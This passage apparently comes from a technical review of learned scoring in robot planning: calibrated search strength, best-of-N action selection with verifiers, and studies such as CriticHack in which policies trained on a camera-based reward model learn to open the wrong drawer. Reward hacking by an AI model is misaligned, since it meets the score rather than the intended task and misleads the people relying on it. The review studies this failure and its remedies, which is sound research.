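Search is worth the risk only if the scores vary more than the scorer's errors do. The first part holds because the predicted gain cannot exceed σ_Ĵ · s, so the guarantee is at most (σ_Ĵ − σ)s. The weights in the second part have the same form as those in Huang and colleagues' pessimistic reranking method.

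Suppose four plans have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1.12, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Choice | Weights on the four plans | Promised gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top plan only | 0, 0, 0, 100% | 1.50 | 1.73 | −0.23 |
| Theorem's weights | 0, 13%, 33%, 54% | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

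Taking only the top plan becomes riskier as the number of plans grows. With 256 plans and normally distributed scores, the best score is about 2.8 standard deviations above average, while s is about 16. A gain is guaranteed only if σ is below about 18% of σ_Ĵ, which requires a correlation of about 0.98 between learned and true returns.

Bakshi and Bose checked the theorem in 2,042 states. When the true size of the errors was known, the theorem's weights never lost true return. Standard hard search gained more on average in 10 of the 13 settings, but in its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of true return. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

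The guarantee covers only the choice among plans in one state, so an episode can still go wrong in other ways. On the plate task, the choices were beneficial in total, but effects beyond the 20-step horizon caused the loss. The planner also executes an average of plans, which can be bad even when the individual plans are good.

### Calibrating how hard to search

On a deployed robot, σ is unknown. Disagreement among five scorers trained on the same labels underestimated it by a factor of up to 2.8, because the scorers made some of the same mistakes.

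Bakshi and Bose estimate it from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. Someone ranks each pair, and c is the share that the scorer orders the same way. The estimates are

ρ = sin(π(c − ½)) and σ = σ_Ĵ · √(1 − ρ²)

If the scorer orders 75% of pairs correctly, ρ is 0.71 and σ is 71% of σ_Ĵ, so the planner searches moderately. At 52%, σ is over 99% of σ_Ĵ and the planner barely searches. At 50% or below, it doesn't search at all.

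The table compares this rule with standard hard search and with a cautious ensemble, which scores each plan by the average of five scorers' outputs minus one standard deviation. "Synthetic" and "human" refer to the drawer labels.

| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Standard hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
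| Cautious ensemble, hard search | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Calibrated search | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The calibrated planner succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks, and kept 86–94% of the copied policy's return with synthetic labels. It was the safest form of search in the study, but running the copied policy without a planner would have been better in four of the five columns. The rule is most useful when a developer doesn't know whether search will help. Search did help on the window task, but the rule's caution reduced the benefit.

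With synthetic labels, the ensemble restored most of the return on the drawer task, and the planner opened the drawer in all 10 runs. In that setting, the planner was reaching unfamiliar states where the five scorers gave different scores. The ensemble helped little on the plate task or with human labels, where the scorers tended to make the same mistakes.

These calibrations used true returns to rank the 100 pairs, but in practice a person would have to rank them. When the researcher who had labelled the training data also ranked the calibration pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With another researcher's rankings, it succeeded in all 10. Both researchers called about 70% of the pairs ties, which left only the easier pairs and made the scorer look more accurate than it was. Correcting for ties raised the first researcher's result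 to 10 out of 10. Someone other than the original labeller should still rank the calibration pairs, because a person who shares the scorer's errors cannot reveal them.

### Labels from the planner's own behaviour

New labels can improve the scorer where the planner uses it. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer scorer on 250 ordinary pairs, ran the planner against it, and labelled 250 more pairs from the resulting episodes. Hard search then scored 834, compared with 504 when the scorer was trained on 500 ordinary pairs. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, above the copied policy and level with the score from 2,000 ordinary labels. This was the most effective remedy in the study, though they tested it only on the drawer.

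Control engineers have reached a similar design. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues, 2025) trained a planner's objective on comparisons of trajectories, and the resulting behaviour matched the preferences in simulation. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of comparisons needed. One of its two methods repeatedly runs the latest learned controller from a new starting state and compares its trajectory with one from an earlier controller. On a system of oscillating masses, both methods matched the preferences better than random sampling did, and with fewer comparisons. They compare only trajectories with the same starting state, since a trajectory that starts at the goal would win any comparison without showing which plan is better elsewhere.

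*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) steers the planner toward uncertainty by adding a bonus wherever the members of its ensembles disagree. It plans with a learned reward, a learned model of the environment and a learned estimate of the last state's value. Averaged over training on ten simulated arm tasks, it succeeded 76.1% of the time, compared with 62.6% for a version without the bonuses or the matching choice of questions. Two methods that don't plan succeeded about 61% of the time.

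Bakshi and Bose's results suggest that this kind of optimism is risky when the scorer is fixed. Their optimistic planner, modelled on UBP2, never succeeded on the plate and opened the drawer in 2 of 10 runs with synthetic labels. UBP2 itself plans optimistically only while it is still collecting labels. If the scorer overrates a plan, the robot tries it, and the next comparisons can correct the score. Once the label budget runs out, a learned policy replaces the planner. The labels in Nabail and colleagues' experiments also came from the true reward, so they included no near-ties judged by humans.

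### How far the planner results reach

Bakshi and Bose found the same effect when they repeated two tasks with a learned model of the environment instead of the perfect simulator. The perfect scorer still beat the copied policy, while harder search against the learned scorer lowered the return from 377 to 255 on the cheetah task and from 842 to 650 on the drawer task. The learned environment model itself can also be exploited. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, and derives a planning horizon that is safe under a looser definition of exploitation.

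A scorer that used camera images did no better. It ordered 87% of held-out drawer pairs correctly, and hard search against it opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs.

All of these tests ran in simulation with small networks. The human labels for the drawer and plate tasks came from two people, the researchers themselves. Most results average ten runs (five scorers with two starting states each), so differences of a few dozen points mean little. The drop from 898 to 216 is far too large to be noise, but the number of labels needed to make search safe may be very different for a large model trained on many tasks.

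### Choosing among sampled actions

Many robots use a simpler procedure than planning. A policy proposes N actions, a verifier scores them, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one. Robotics researchers call this best-of-N, but it is one-step selection because the robot repeats the choice at every step. The score therefore has to reflect what each action leads to.

Bakshi and Bose tested using a learned verifier to choose among N noisy versions of the copied policy's action. Taking a single noisy action at each step gave a return of 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. With a verifier trained on 500 pairs, choosing among 16 actions lowered these returns to 530 and 375, and the plate return was already lower at N = 4. With a verifier trained on 2,000 pairs, selection beat a single noisy action at every N tested.

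Much larger verifiers have produced better results on real robots. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier with 7 billion parameters on 20 million comparisons. Each comparison was between actions sampled from a robot policy, and the preferred action was the one closer to what a human demonstrator had done in the same state. The verifier was therefore trained on the kind of actions it would have to rank. On four real tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, using the verifier to choose among 16 actions raised the success rate from 35% to 60%, with 40 trials for each method.

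Kwok and colleagues also compared RoboMonkey's verifier with V-GPS, a value function learned from recorded robot data. The actions V-GPS chose moved further from the demonstrator's as the number of candidates rose above eight, while those RoboMonkey chose kept getting closer up to 64. The test gave RoboMonkey an advantage, because its training labels measured the same distance and its training data came from the same dataset as the test states.

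In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a verifier choose among rephrased instructions as well as actions. In simulation, this improved performance by 22% on familiar tasks and 13% on unfamiliar ones, compared with using the same data to train the policy further. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), however, even always picking the best of the sampled attempts would have raised success only from 31% to 48%, because the policy often proposed nothing that worked.

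Averages can also hide tasks on which selection does harm. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, added errors to a simulator that served as the verifier, such as 10 cm of noise in predicted object positions. They tested 60 simulated cases in which the robot had to finish a task without breaking a safety rule.

| | Finished safely | Broke a safety rule |
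|---|---|---|
| One action, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, faulty verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, accurate verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

The faulty verifiers still helped a little overall, but they lost most of the improvement in safety. When the task was handing over a soda can, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose examples like this one after seeing the results, and each percentage for that task is based on ten episodes.

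Rejecting every action the verifier predicts to be unsafe doesn't solve this. With noisy positions, the number of selected unsafe actions that had passed such a filter rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. Sampling among high-scoring actions, instead of always taking the top one, raised safe completion by over four percentage points when the errors were in the robot's simulated movements, but helped much less with noisy positions.

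### Training a policy on camera-based scores

Training a policy on a learned score can make a failure more common even as the success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and left the wrong-drawer share almost unchanged.

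Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because most of the failures it was tested on were easy to recognize. Given one success and one failure from the starting policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that achieved little. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

A calculation from the starting policy's behaviour predicts the outcome. If training maximizes the score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, and β is large, the share of attempts with outcome k changes by a factor of about

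exp((average score of k − average score of all attempts) / β)

Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer attempts both score above the overall average, so both become more common and replace attempts that achieve little, even though successes score slightly higher. If a mistake can replace only certain outcomes, its score should be compared with the scores of those outcomes instead of all attempts. In a block-stacking task, for example, stacking the wrong block mainly replaced stacking the right one.

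Luo and colleagues used this rule in nine studies, and in each one it correctly predicted whether the mistake would become more common. They made seven of the predictions before training. The check needs only 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, but someone has to think of the mistake in advance and label it.

The failure also appeared on a physical robot arm. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, and policies trained on Robometer did so in 24.2%. To repair the reward, the researchers returned every object that the instruction didn't mention to its original position in the simulator, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned an average of 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. On the physical arm, policies trained on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded about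 as often as those trained on the original reward. The repair needs no human labels, but it works only where a simulator can reset the objects.
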